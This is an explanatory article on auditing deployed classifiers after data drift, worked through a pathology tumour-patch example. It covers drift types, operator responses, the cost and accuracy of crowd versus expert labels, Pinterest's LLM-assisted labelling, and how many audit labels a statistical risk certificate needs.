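# Cheap and expert human labels for auditing deployed classifiers

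## The decisions an operator faces when data change

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or images of tissue into tumour or normal. Developers fit it to examples for which people have supplied the right answers, known as labels, and then run it on inputs that nobody has labelled. Its error rate on these inputs is unknown unless someone checks. The inputs also tend to change after launch, so the operator (whoever is responsible for the running system) has to keep deciding whether to pay people to check the classifier's outputs, alter the model, or hand its cases to humans. That decision depends partly on how much each checked answer costs and how accurate the checker is.

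### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Pathology provides a well-measured example. To find out whether breast cancer has spread, pathologists examine thin stained slices of lymph node, often as scanned images. *WILDS* (2020), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, is a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data. Its pathology dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains 455,954 small square patches from scans of 50 slides from five hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) defines a patch as tumour if pathologists marked any pixel in its central area as tumour. Half the patches in each set are tumour, so guessing would be right half the time.

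Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained a standard image network on three of the hospitals. It correctly classified 96.6% of held-back patches from those three hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two hospitals absent from its training data. The 96.6% is somewhat inflated because the held-back patches come from the same slides as the training patches, but the gap is still large. The gap is also hard to predict. The comparable model in *WILDS* scored 70.3% at the harder hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

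Suppose a laboratory runs this classifier on patches from the three original hospitals, then starts receiving patches from the hospital where the classifier is right 67.3% of the time. Suppose also that the main cause of the lower accuracy is a different scanner.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed classifier receives, or in the correct labels for that data. The new scanner causes covariate drift, meaning that the inputs change while the correct label for a given piece of tissue stays the same. If x is an input and y is its label, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. The change can be easy to see. In sample images from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tiles from the Utrecht hospital in the Camelyon data are markedly more purple than tiles of matching tissue from Nijmegen. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical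 whole-slide images* compared three scanner models and found differences in colour, density and noise that generally did not interfere with a pathologist's reading.

In concept drift, the correct label for a given input changes. The new hospital's images might look just like the old ones, but its pathologists might count tiny clusters of cells as tumour where the earlier hospitals did not. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a program that chooses among an operator's possible responses. The paper simulates concept drift on Camelyon17 by flipping labels with probability 0.10 or 0.20. At 0.20, a classifier's error rate would rise from 3.4% to about 22% (0.034 × 0.8 + 0.966 × 0.2), with no change in the images or the model.

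Random label flips are a crude stand-in for new annotation criteria, though, because new criteria follow a rule that a retrained model could learn. After random flips at these rates, the old answer is still the best guess for every patch, so a retrained model has nothing new to learn. Elsewhere, the same paper flips labels only on patches where the model had low confidence, which is closer to a real dispute over borderline tissue.

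Some writers call covariate drift "virtual" and concept drift "real", terms that *What Changed?* (2026) treats as standard. Either kind can be subgroup drift, which affects only one part of the data. Lamaakal and colleagues produce subgroup drift by altering the stain of a minority slice of patches, 15% in one version. If the example classifier did no better than a coin flip on that slice and kept its 3.4% error elsewhere, its overall error would be only about 10%. An operator who watched the average might see little reason to act, although the classifier would be useless for patients in the slice. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic text, therefore combines a global drift measure with separate signals for the harmful part of the data.

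### Risk, threshold and delay

To act on any of this the operator needs a number. In the scheme of Lamaakal and colleagues that number is the risk, the classifier's average loss over a window of recent inputs:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in W_t} \ell_i$$

Here W_t is the set of the latest N inputs at time step t, and ℓ_i is 1 if the classifier got input i wrong and 0 if it got it right. The risk threshold τ is the highest risk at which the operator lets the classifier act unaided. The paper sets N to 1,024 and τ to 0.20, so 205 or more errors in a window exceed the threshold. The example classifier would make about 35 errors per window at its original hospitals and about 335 at the new one. The 0.20 threshold is a benchmark setting, and a real hospital would presumably want a much lower one.

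Averaging over a window makes the risk slow to reflect a change in the data. When patches from the new hospital start to arrive, most of the window is still old patches. With an error rate of 32.7% on the new patches, the average passes 0.20 only after about 580 of them, and by then the classifier has misjudged about 190. At the unseen hospital with the lower error rate, 21.3%, this takes about 950 patches. A shorter window would react sooner, but its average would vary more by chance because it would include fewer cases.

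Label delay, the time between an input's arrival and the arrival of its correct label, adds to the lag. Lamaakal and colleagues fix it at 50 steps, so the latest window they can check ends 50 steps before the present. Outside a benchmark, the delay varies and some labels never arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes feedback as delayed or incomplete in many domains.

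The operator can also let the classifier answer some inputs and abstain on others. Coverage is the share of inputs it decides itself. A safety violation is a time step at which the risk of the classifier's decisions, excluding abstentions, exceeds the threshold. The count of violations is easy to misread because it treats a step with a risk of 0.21 the same as one with a risk of 0.60 and leaves out mistakes by the humans who take over. An operator could also reach zero violations by handing nearly every case to humans, so Lamaakal and colleagues include a minimum coverage in their definition of safe operation.

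### Why unlabelled signals are not enough

Labels cost money and arrive late, so operators look first at signals they can compute without them. One common signal is the distance between recent inputs and a reference set collected in normal conditions, usually measured after the network has converted each image into a list of numbers. Another is the classifier's confidence in its answers. A new scanner would very likely change both. But the operator wants to know whether the shift is harmful, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines as raising the expected loss too far above its normal level. Inputs can change a lot without raising the loss that much.

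Scanner studies show that the same kind of change in the data can reduce one classifier's accuracy and barely affect another's. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that recent pathology models still suffer from scanner bias, meaning that their outputs for the same tissue can vary with the scanner. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, performance barely differed across three scanners, with AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so errors at a fixed cut-off could still have changed. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas and similar-looking tumours, classifiers built on several image models lost accuracy when the training and test slides came from different makes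 of scanner, but those built on TITAN and UNI-v2 held up. A detector that compared the raw images would have raised the same alarm for all of these classifiers.

Errors can also rise without a detectable change in the classifier's inputs or outputs. If two hospitals send identical images and differ only in what their pathologists count as tumour, the classifier gives both the same answers with the same confidence. Any statistic computed from inputs and outputs is then the same for both hospitals, even if their error rates differ. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), a paper on monitoring deployed models, makes this point about concept drift. It adds that covariate drift can also go unnoticed, because images have so many dimensions that a detector may lack the samples to find every change. It concludes that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fall in accuracy.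 *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes an adversarial version in fraud detection, where criminals change their methods while keeping the overall pattern of inputs the same.

Lower confidence may be a more promising sign that a classifier is making more errors, but only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration may not hold on new data. *PRISM* (2026) transferred eight pathology models between every ordered pair of Camelyon17 hospitals and found that calibration after the transfer depended mostly on the destination hospital. Without labels from the new hospital, an operator cannot know whether the classifier is calibrated there.

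These signals can still help an operator decide when to buy labels. Ginart and colleagues compared three ways of timing purchases of expert labels on eight data streams. Buying labels only when a detector raised an alarm often beat buying them on a fixed schedule, but on some streams it did much worse. Their own method, which lets the detector speed up or slow down the buying but never stop it, gave the best overall trade-off between the number of labels bought and the error in the accuracy estimate. Other researchers try to estimate current performance without recent labels, as in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Any such estimate has to assume something about how inputs now relate to correct labels, and the example of the two hospitals shows that unlabelled data alone cannot test that assumption.

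### Six things an operator can do

In an audit, the operator buys correct labels for a sample of recent inputs to estimate the classifier's current risk. In the example, a pathologist reads a random selection of patches from the new hospital, and the operator counts the classifier's mistakes. The sample has to be random because if the pathologist read only the patches that look odd, the operator would learn the error rate on those patches rather than on all patches from the hospital.

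Recalibrating a classifier means adjusting its stated confidence to match how often it is right. Lamaakal and colleagues do this by fitting a single number to the labelled data, which does not change the category chosen for any patch. The adjustment can therefore reduce errors only indirectly, for instance by improving the choice of patches on which to abstain.

Adapting, or test-time adaptation, means updating the deployed model on incoming inputs, usually without labels. A common method adjusts the network to make its answers on recent patches more confident. This may help it classify patches with an unfamiliar stain, but it can also make the network more confident in wrong answers, and the procedure itself doesn't show which has happened.

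An operator who falls back has the classifier abstain on some or all inputs and sends those cases to a human or a safer process. Fewer of the model's mistakes then reach anyone, though the model itself is no more accurate.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of the model that passed its checks. This is a good remedy when a recent update caused the problem. It is less likely to help when the cause is a new scanner, because the earlier version was not trained on data from that scanner either.

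Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data, including any new labels, and deploying the result. It is often the only real fix for concept drift, because the model has to learn new answers. It is also slow. Lamaakal and colleagues allow at most one retraining every 800 steps and one rollback every 400.

The table lists the actions and the costs that Lamaakal and colleagues assign to them in arbitrary units, with doing nothing set at zero.

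| Action | What it does | Needs labels? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Measures the error rate | Yes, from recent inputs | 0.05 per label |
| Recalibrate | Changes the model's stated confidence | Yes, but audit labels will do | 0.2 |
| Adapt | Changes the model | Usually not | 1.0 |
| Fall back | Limits harm | Not to begin, though people may have to decide the cases | 0.3 |
| Roll back | Changes the model back to an earlier version | No new ones | 1.5 |
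| Retrain | Changes the model | Yes | 12.0 |

### When a label costs ten times more

Only the audit measures the error rate, so a rise in its price matters. One round of adaptation costs as much as 100 labels at 0.01 units per label, but only ten at 0.10 units. Ginart and colleagues describe the operator's problem as minimising L = cQ + R, where c is the price of a label, Q is the average number of labels bought per step, and R is the penalty for misjudging the classifier's accuracy. As c rises, the best policy buys fewer labels and accepts a larger R. If a label costs ten times more, which actions replace the audits, and are the decisions that still go out as safe as before?

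The answer depends partly on what else becomes more expensive. In the table, falling back costs 0.3 whatever the price of a label. But in a hospital, the same pathologist may both check the audit sample and take over cases from the classifier, so if her time is expensive, auditing and falling back are both expensive.

The price of a label needs to be considered separately from its accuracy. Lamaakal and colleagues vary only the price, and every label their program buys comes from the dataset itself. An operator who chooses between a technician's quick check and a specialist's reading changes both price and accuracy. Suppose the technician mislabels one patch in ten at random, and the classifier's true error rate is 15%, below the 20% threshold. The audit will show an error rate of about 22% (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1), and the operator will withdraw a classifier that met the standard. If an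 unfamiliar stain instead misleads the technician on the same patches as the classifier, the audit will count their shared mistakes as correct answers, and a classifier over the threshold can stay in service. Cheap labels allow a larger sample, which reduces sampling error but corrects neither of these problems.

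## What cheap and expert labels cost and how accurate they are

### What goes into a price

The price of a label depends first on the labeler's wage and the time spent on each item. For example, if a lay worker earns $20 an hour and spends 20 seconds on an image, the label costs about $0.11. If a specialist earns $200 an hour and spends two minutes on the same image, the label costs about $6.67. That is 60 times as much, because the specialist earns ten times the wage and takes six times as long.

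One lay judgement is often not enough, however. According to Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, a paper on the cost of annotation, the most common way to secure quality is to collect several judgements per item and take the majority answer. Someone also has to check the workers. If w is the hourly wage, t the hours per judgement, k the number of judgements per item and q the spending on checks per item, a finished label costs

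$$c = kwt + q$$

If seven lay workers judge each image and the specialist rereads one image in twenty, the cheap label costs about $1.11 ($0.78 for the votes and $0.33 for the checks), and the ratio of expert to cheap label cost falls from 60 to 6. If the operator wants three specialists to read each image, the ratio rises to 18.

An operator can check workers by slipping in items with known answers, having an expert review some of the work, or comparing workers with one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to check people who choose the better of two chatbot answers in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, a worker either considers an item properly or flips a coin. On a yes-or-no task with a right answer, a worker who flipped a coin for one item in five would get one item in ten wrong through inattention alone.

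Liu and colleagues argue that expert review works poorly for preferences, because careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. They propose testing each worker's consistency instead. Expert review makes more sense for auditing a classifier, because an audit assumes that every item has a right answer. A worker who always made the same mistake would also pass a consistency test.

The formula leaves out waiting time, which adds to the label delay described earlier. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that human labels take days to weeks at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, while labels from a language model take less than 24 hours.

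### Published prices

Actual prices can be far from the one in the illustration. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), a paper on medical diagnostic benchmarks, reports that three clinical doctoral students each received 100 yuan ($14) for about an hour of work. They needed around two minutes to assess a medical question and two responses, so each judgement cost about $0.47, a fourteenth of the illustration's price for the same amount of time. The students had at least a year of clinical experience but were not specialists, and a hospital may have to pay its own staff much more than this one-off student payment.

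In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked users of a phone app to sort short ultrasound clips by whether they showed B-lines, bright streaks that are a sign of lung congestion. The app gives accurate users prizes instead of wages. Over 138 hours, 426 people gave 99,238 opinions for $1,100 in prizes, which works out to about 1.1 cents per opinion.

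The researchers counted an opinion only if the person who gave it had recently been right on at least 80% of the clips that already had labels. This left 34,363 opinions, at about 3.2 cents each. Seven of these per clip were enough to get close to the crowd's best accuracy, so a finished label would cost about 22 cents in prizes.

That figure leaves out the app company's own costs and the experts' work. Six experts first labelled 195 clips so that the app could train and score its users. At their average speed, this took about five hours in total, which would cost about $1,000 at the assumed $200 an hour, nearly as much as all the prizes. An operator would have to repeat some of this work whenever the correct answers changed.

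The experts were also much faster than the specialist in the illustration. On average they reviewed 393 clips in 1.7 hours, or about 16 seconds per clip. At $200 an hour, one expert opinion would cost about 87 cents, roughly four times the price of the crowd's label.

### When several cheap votes match an expert

Majority voting works well when workers make independent mistakes and each is right more often than not. If each of n workers is wrong with probability φ, and n is odd, Liao and colleagues give the probability of a wrong majority as

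$$P_{\text{err}}(n,\varphi) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\varphi^k(1-\varphi)^{n-k}$$

With φ = 0.2, the error rate of a majority vote falls from 20% for one worker to about 10% for three, 6% for five and 3% for seven. But if an item is confusing enough to mislead 60% of workers, a majority vote of seven is wrong 71% of the time, compared with 60% for one worker.

In the ultrasound study, the crowd's majority answer matched the majority answer of six experts on 87.9% of 198 test clips. Individual experts matched the expert majority on 85.0% of clips on average, and the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.15). Agreement varied widely between types of clip.

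| Type of clip | Number of clips | Average expert | Crowd majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The crowd did best on normal clips, which made up 70% of the set. On separate B-lines, a subtler finding, it was right only half the time, though the gap to the experts could be chance because there were so few of these clips (P = 0.09). If all three types count equally, the crowd falls slightly behind the experts, with 76.1% against 78.2%. A struggling classifier probably makes many of its errors on subtle cases, so the middle row matters more to an auditor than the total.

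The crowd was also unusual in that just over half of the people whose opinions counted reported medical experience. Some of the study's authors work for the company that runs the app.

*Crowdsourced human-based computational approach for tagging peripheral blood smear sample images* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, classified cells in blood images from patients with sickle cell disease. The F-measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1, was 0.78 for individual workers and 0.88 for the combined answers of five. The best automated method scored 0.95. If an operator audited that method against the workers' combined answers, the disagreements would probably be the workers' mistakes more often than the method's.

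The Mechanical Turk workers did not become more accurate with practice, but users of the ultrasound app did, reaching about 80% accuracy after about 75 test clips. The app showed them the accepted label right after many of their answers, which may have helped.

In content moderation, the correct label depends on a written policy. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of labeller on posts that specialists had labelled under the platform's adult-content policy. The majority of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. It caught 4.0 points more of the violations and wrongly flagged 2.8 points fewer of the harmless posts. Dobi and colleagues found similar gains in two policy areas, where three votes raised the F-measure by 3.4 and 2.7 points. Both papers report only differences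 from the single reviewer, so readers can't tell how far three reviewers fall short of a specialist.

Cheap labellers can do well on one question about an image and badly on another. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find faulty items in image datasets, compares medical crowd workers with three dermatologists, each with more than five years of practice. The workers agreed with the dermatologists' majority on 96% of images when spotting off-topic or near-duplicate pictures, but on only 67% when spotting wrong labels. Spotting wrong labels is very close to auditing a classifier's answers.

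Besides the workers, disagreement among the dermatologists about which labels were wrong also contributed to the low figure. Their agreement, measured by a coefficient called alpha, was about 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### What counts as correct when experts disagree

Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which also corrects for chance. For two labellers, it is

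$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two readers who agree on 80% of images, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. A high kappa does not make the labels correct. Tian and colleagues point out that reviewers who agree with each other but not with the specialists have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way.

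Even qualified people can disagree severely. Four pathologists separately marked the cells they considered relevant in *CytoCrowd* (2026), a dataset of 446 microscope images of cells. Only 11.37% of the cells were marked by all four, and 34.78% were marked by just one. A senior expert then settled the reference labels. Finding cells in a large image is harder than classifying a small patch, so some of this disagreement probably comes from pathologists overlooking cells.

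The choice of reference labels can greatly change a labeller's measured accuracy. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) took 50 knee X-rays from a public collection that listed 25 as healthy and 25 as arthritic. One certified radiologist and two radiologists in training regraded them on a five-grade scale without seeing the public labels. Their kappa was 0.18 on the full scale and 0.38 on whether the knee was arthritic. After discussing their disagreements, they put 23 of the 50 images in the doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic, and judged five of the 25 "healthy" knees to be arthritic.

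In the same study, 51 high-school students without medical training labelled the X-rays. Their unaided answers matched the public labels 60.4% of the time and the panel's labels 78.4% of the time, but the second figure covers only the 27 images that the panel did not consider doubtful. Of those, 21 were arthritic, so a student who answered "arthritic" every time would have scored 77.8%. Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel was closer to the truth. The panel graded more severely overall than the original readers, and the difference may come from its grading habits.

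An operator who switches to a panel with a different threshold for applying a label could therefore mistake the change of panel for concept drift. Having both panels label some of the same items would help distinguish the two.

Scoring experts against their own panel's labels also favours them, because each expert's vote helps to decide the right answer. When Duggan and colleagues scored each expert against the other five, the experts' average fell from 85.0% to 80.8%. The crowd stayed at about 87%, and its lead over the experts became statistically significant. However, the app had trained its users on labels from the same six experts, so part of the crowd's score may reflect how well it had learned this panel's conventions.

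Sometimes a laboratory test can confirm a label. In Camelyon16, a competition to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, the organisers verified metastases in the training slides with an additional stain that makes tumour cells easier to see. In *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms*, the paper on the competition, 11 pathologists also read 129 test slides in a flexible two-hour session meant to resemble routine work, which allowed less than a minute per slide. They reached an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.966 without a time limit, according to the review *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*.

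Only one pathologist read the slides without a time limit, so some of the difference may be due to that person's skill. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that an operator who saves money by hurrying experts may get much less accurate labels.

### How many experts to ask

Asking the same number of people about every item wastes money on easy items. Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, propose a program that keeps asking until it is confident enough in the answer. It gives each person a trust score r, an estimate of how often they are right:

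$$r = \frac{s+1}{t+2}$$

Here t is the number of items the person has labelled and s is the estimated number they got right. Someone with no record starts at 0.5. For each new item, the program asks two people and works out how probable each possible label is:

$$P(z) \propto \prod_i \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if person } i \text{ chose } z \\ \dfrac{1-r_i}{C-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

C is the number of categories. If the most probable label passes a set threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it asks another person.

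Suppose there are two categories, everyone has a trust score of 0.8, and the threshold is 90%. If the first two people agree, their label is 94% likely to be correct (0.64 / 0.68), and the program stops. If they disagree, it collects a third vote, which brings one of the labels to 80%. A fourth vote for the same label brings it to 94%. So easy items need two judgements, and disputed ones need four or more.

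On a dataset of 291 tweets about the weather, this approach reached an accuracy of 0.88 with an average of six people per item, whereas asking a fixed number of people required 12. The "experts" were Mechanical Turk workers. In the paper's medical dataset, six neural networks stood in for pathologists. The saving may carry over to doctors, but Bary and colleagues leave clinical validation to future work.

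The calculation also assumes that people make independent mistakes. The program has no correct answers, so it estimates how much to trust each person by comparing people's labels. If several doctors share the same misconception, their agreement can raise their trust scores, and the program may stop early with the wrong label.

Liao and colleagues save money by cancelling judgements before anyone makes them. Their method predicts which workers are likely to disagree with the eventual majority on an item. The main predictors were the ambiguity of the image, differences in skill between workers, and fatigue during a shift. In simulations on logs from a professional labelling platform, the method removed over 35% of repeat judgements and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The second figure measures agreement with the original majority, so any mistakes the majority made would remain.

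Another option, which Duggan and colleagues suggest for ultrasound, is to pay experts only for the items on which cheap labellers disagree. On clips where at least 80% of the crowd's opinions agreed, the crowd's label matched the experts' 96% of the time. That may be accurate enough for building a training set, but it may not be for an audit. The tumour classifier described earlier was wrong on only 3.4% of patches from its original hospitals, so the crowd's errors would be about as common as the errors the audit was supposed to measure.

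### Showing reviewers the model's answer

An operator can ask people to label inputs blind or show them the classifier's answer and ask whether it is right. Checking an answer can be quicker and, in some settings, more accurate. The review *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes an experiment by Steiner and colleagues in which six pathologists read 70 slides of lymph node tissue with and without a model that outlined areas likely to contain tumour. The pathologists detected 91% of micrometastases (very small deposits of tumour) with the outlines and 83% without them. With the outlines, they also spent less time on slides with micrometastases and on slides without tumour.

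Reviewers who see a classifier's answer may accept it even when it is wrong. Baltay and colleagues tested this with the same students and X-rays, using a classifier that was wrong on 15 of the 50 images according to the public labels. Each student answered without help, then saw the classifier's answer, a confidence score and a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, and gave a final answer. When the classifier was wrong, the students' final answers agreed with it 52% of the time.

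About 400 of the 2,550 final answers agreed with a wrong answer from the classifier, but students switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times in the whole experiment. So in at least 85% of these agreements, the student had made the same mistake before seeing the classifier's answer, and blind labels would have missed these errors too.

Judged by the public labels, seeing the classifier's answer helped students more than it hurt them, because they also corrected 184 of their own wrong answers. The benefit was much smaller when judged by the panel's labels. On the 27 images that the panel considered clear, students corrected 61 wrong answers and changed 40 correct answers to wrong ones. They accepted about 35% of the classifier's wrong answers on these images. All of the accepted errors were missed cases of arthritis, the only kind of error the classifier made on these images.

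The students also rejected many of the classifier's correct answers. Their final answers disagreed with the classifier 33.5% of the time, close to its 30% error rate by the public labels. An auditor who used the disagreement rate to estimate the error rate would have been nearly right by luck, because the students' false objections roughly offset the errors they missed.

The students were untrained teenagers and the classifier was deliberately mediocre, so the exact rates probably do not apply to a hospital. The study's procedure is still useful for an operator who wants both a good diagnosis and a fair audit. A reviewer can record a blind answer, see the classifier's answer, and then make the final decision. The operator can audit the classifier against the blind answer, which it cannot have influenced, and use the final answer as the patient's diagnosis. The students might well have accepted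 more of the classifier's mistakes if they had seen its answer before giving their own.

### How Pinterest buys labels

Dobi and colleagues describe a labelling system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of the day's views went to content that broke a given policy. The system measures harm on the platform rather than a classifier's error rate. Like a classifier audit, though, it needs many labels quickly, and specialists are expensive.

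Each day Pinterest's system draws a random sample of content, weighted towards posts that many people saw or that existing safety models rate as risky. It corrects for that weighting when calculating the result. Typical budgets for three policy areas are 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day. A multimodal language model, which can read both images and text, follows instructions that policy specialists have reviewed and gives each post a label, a short reason and a confidence score. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, not to take action against posts.

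Specialists label relatively few posts, which form a "gold set" for testing the language model. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest checks the model against the gold set and against the majority vote of three human reviewers. After the launch, it sends a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers and repeats the test on updated gold sets. If the estimate changes suddenly, staff rerun the labelling on the same posts. Specialists then review the posts that contributed most to the change before staff accept it as real.

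The two Pinterest papers report different savings. Dobi and colleagues report that operational costs fell more than tenfold and, elsewhere, that the cost per thousand labels fell by about 95%, or twentyfold. Tian and colleagues report a saving of over thirtyfold, comparing the language model with three human votes per post. A single vote costs about a third as much, so a different baseline could explain much of the gap.

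Language models labeled roughly as well as one trained non-specialist reviewer, though individual models differed a lot. In Tian and colleagues' tests, one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a share of violations 22.5 points higher than a single reviewer did, but its false-alarm rate was 47.7 points higher. A version of GPT-5 was 0.9 points more accurate than the reviewer overall. Dobi and colleagues later combined the votes of three language models and came within 1.8 points of the single reviewer's F-measure in one policy area and 0.6 points in another. Pinterest puts the most weight on avoiding false alarms, because when violations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can badly inflate the estimate of how common they are.

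Even with cheap labels, Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes in the estimate came less from sampling error than from unclear cases, how the model interpreted the policy, and shifts in the topics people posted about. A bigger daily sample does not fix problems of interpretation, so staff have to improve the instructions and pay for more human checks.

Pinterest also needs new expert labels whenever it changes a policy, because the change can alter which label is correct for a post, a form of concept drift. Tian and colleagues describe how specialists relabel the existing gold set under the new policy and compare the old and new labels to see which posts have changed category. Pinterest then retests its human reviewers and language models against the new labels alone.

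## How many labels an audit needs

A pathologist who checks 20 random patches may draw 20 that the classifier got right. The error rate in an audit sample can be lower than the classifier's real risk, so the operator has to add a margin for sampling error. For now, we assume that every label is correct and that sampling error is the only problem.

### The certificate

A certificate is an upper bound on current risk, computed from audit labels, that holds with a stated probability. Lamaakal and colleagues calculate it as the observed error rate plus a margin:

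$$U_t = \hat{R}_t + \text{rad}(n_t, \delta_t)$$

Here R̂_t is the share of errors among the n_t labelled inputs, δ_t is the accepted chance that the bound fails at step t, and rad is the margin. Drift2Act lets the classifier keep answering while U_t is at most the risk threshold of 0.20. If U_t is higher, the classifier abstains and Drift2Act schedules a rollback or a retraining.

The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. A certificate above 0.20 can therefore mean that the classifier makes many errors or only that the operator has bought few labels, and Drift2Act responds the same way in either case.

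The calculation requires a uniform sample, in which each of the 1,024 inputs in the window has the same chance of selection. The error rate in the sample is then evidence about the error rate in the whole window, whatever caused the errors, so the certificate needs no assumption about the type of drift.

### A single check

The simplest audit tests the classifier once. If the true risk were exactly 20%, the chance that n random labels would reveal no classifier errors would be 0.8^n, which is 5.5% for 13 labels and 4.4% for 14. So 14 labels that reveal no errors are enough to certify a risk below 20% with 95% confidence.

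If the sample contains e errors, the operator adds up the chances of seeing e or fewer at a true risk of 20%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{e}\binom{n}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{\,n-k} \le 0.05$$

One error in 22 labels passes this test. Five errors in 50 also pass, with a sum of 4.8%, but six errors in 50 fail, with a sum of 10.3%.

The test limits only the chance of passing a bad classifier, so a good one may still fail. The tumour classifier, with its 3.4% error rate at the original hospitals, would pass a 14-label test, which allows no errors, only 62% of the time. With 50 labels and up to five errors allowed, it would pass about 99% of the time. Fourteen labels are the minimum, but a sensible operator would buy more.

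Classifiers with error rates close to the threshold need many more labels. With 200 labels, the test allows up to 30 errors, and a classifier with a true error rate of 15% would pass only a little over half the time.

### Checking at every step

An operator who repeats a 95% check gets repeated chances to be fooled. If a classifier's risk is right at the threshold, 14 independent checks give it about an even chance of passing at least one. Lamaakal and colleagues deal with this by dividing the 5% among all the steps:

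$$\delta_t = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so these shares add up to exactly 0.05. Step 1 gets about 0.03 and step 1,000 gets about 0.00000003. The chance of a failure at one or more steps is at most the sum of the shares, even though neighbouring windows contain mostly the same inputs.

The authors then divide each share again, by the number of labels, so that the operator can look at the results after each label and stop at any time. They put the result into Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. The margin becomes

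$$\text{rad}(n,\delta_t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta_t}}$$

If the sample has no errors, a certificate of at most 0.20 requires at least 180 labels at step 1 and 371 at step 1,000. The certificate meets this bound when the logarithm is at most 0.08n, where n is the number of labels. At step 1, the logarithm is 14.38 with 180 labels, within the limit of 14.40, but with 179 labels it is 14.37, above the limit of 14.32. At step 1,000, the logarithm is 29.64 with 371 labels, and the limit is 29.68.

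Most of the increase from 14 to 180 comes from the allowance for stopping early. For a single check with no errors, replacing the exact binomial calculation with Hoeffding's inequality raises the requirement from 14 labels to 38. Using the smaller share of the 5% at step 1 raises it to 44, and the allowance for stopping early raises it to 180. But Drift2Act's pseudocode chooses the sample size before it sees the new sample, so Drift2Act doesn't need that allowance. It could instead run an exact binomial check at each step with the same shares of the 5%, which would require 16 error-free labels at step 1 and 78 at step 1,000.

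An operator who does want to stop early can use a better bound. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, a preprint on checking model updates, uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that hold at every sample size at once. It builds up evidence against each possible value m of the risk. For an upper bound, the evidence after n labels is

$$M_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\exp\big(\lambda_i(m-W_i) - v_i\,\psi(\lambda_i)\big)$$

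where W_i is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ_i sets how strongly each label counts. The term v_i is the squared difference between W_i and the average so far, and ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ. The operator rules out m once M_n(m) reaches 2/δ. The penalty v_i is small when the labels vary little, so the bound is tighter for a classifier that is nearly always right.

If λ is capped at one half and the average starts at one half, each error-free label multiplies the evidence against a 20% risk by about 1.1. With Drift2Act's shares, the evidence has to reach about 66 at step 1, which takes 43 error-free labels, and about 66 million at step 1,000, which takes 181.

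| Method | Error-free labels at step 1 | Error-free labels at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial check, sample size chosen first | 16 | 78 |
| Balachandran's confidence sequence | 43 | 181 |
| Drift2Act's bound, corrected for window size | 150 | 268 |
| Drift2Act's bound | 180 | 371 |

The correction in the third row, from Lamaakal and colleagues' appendix, accounts for a sample of 180 being a sizeable part of a window of 1,024. Without it, the margin at step 1 is still about 0.09 even when the operator has labelled the whole window and knows the risk exactly.

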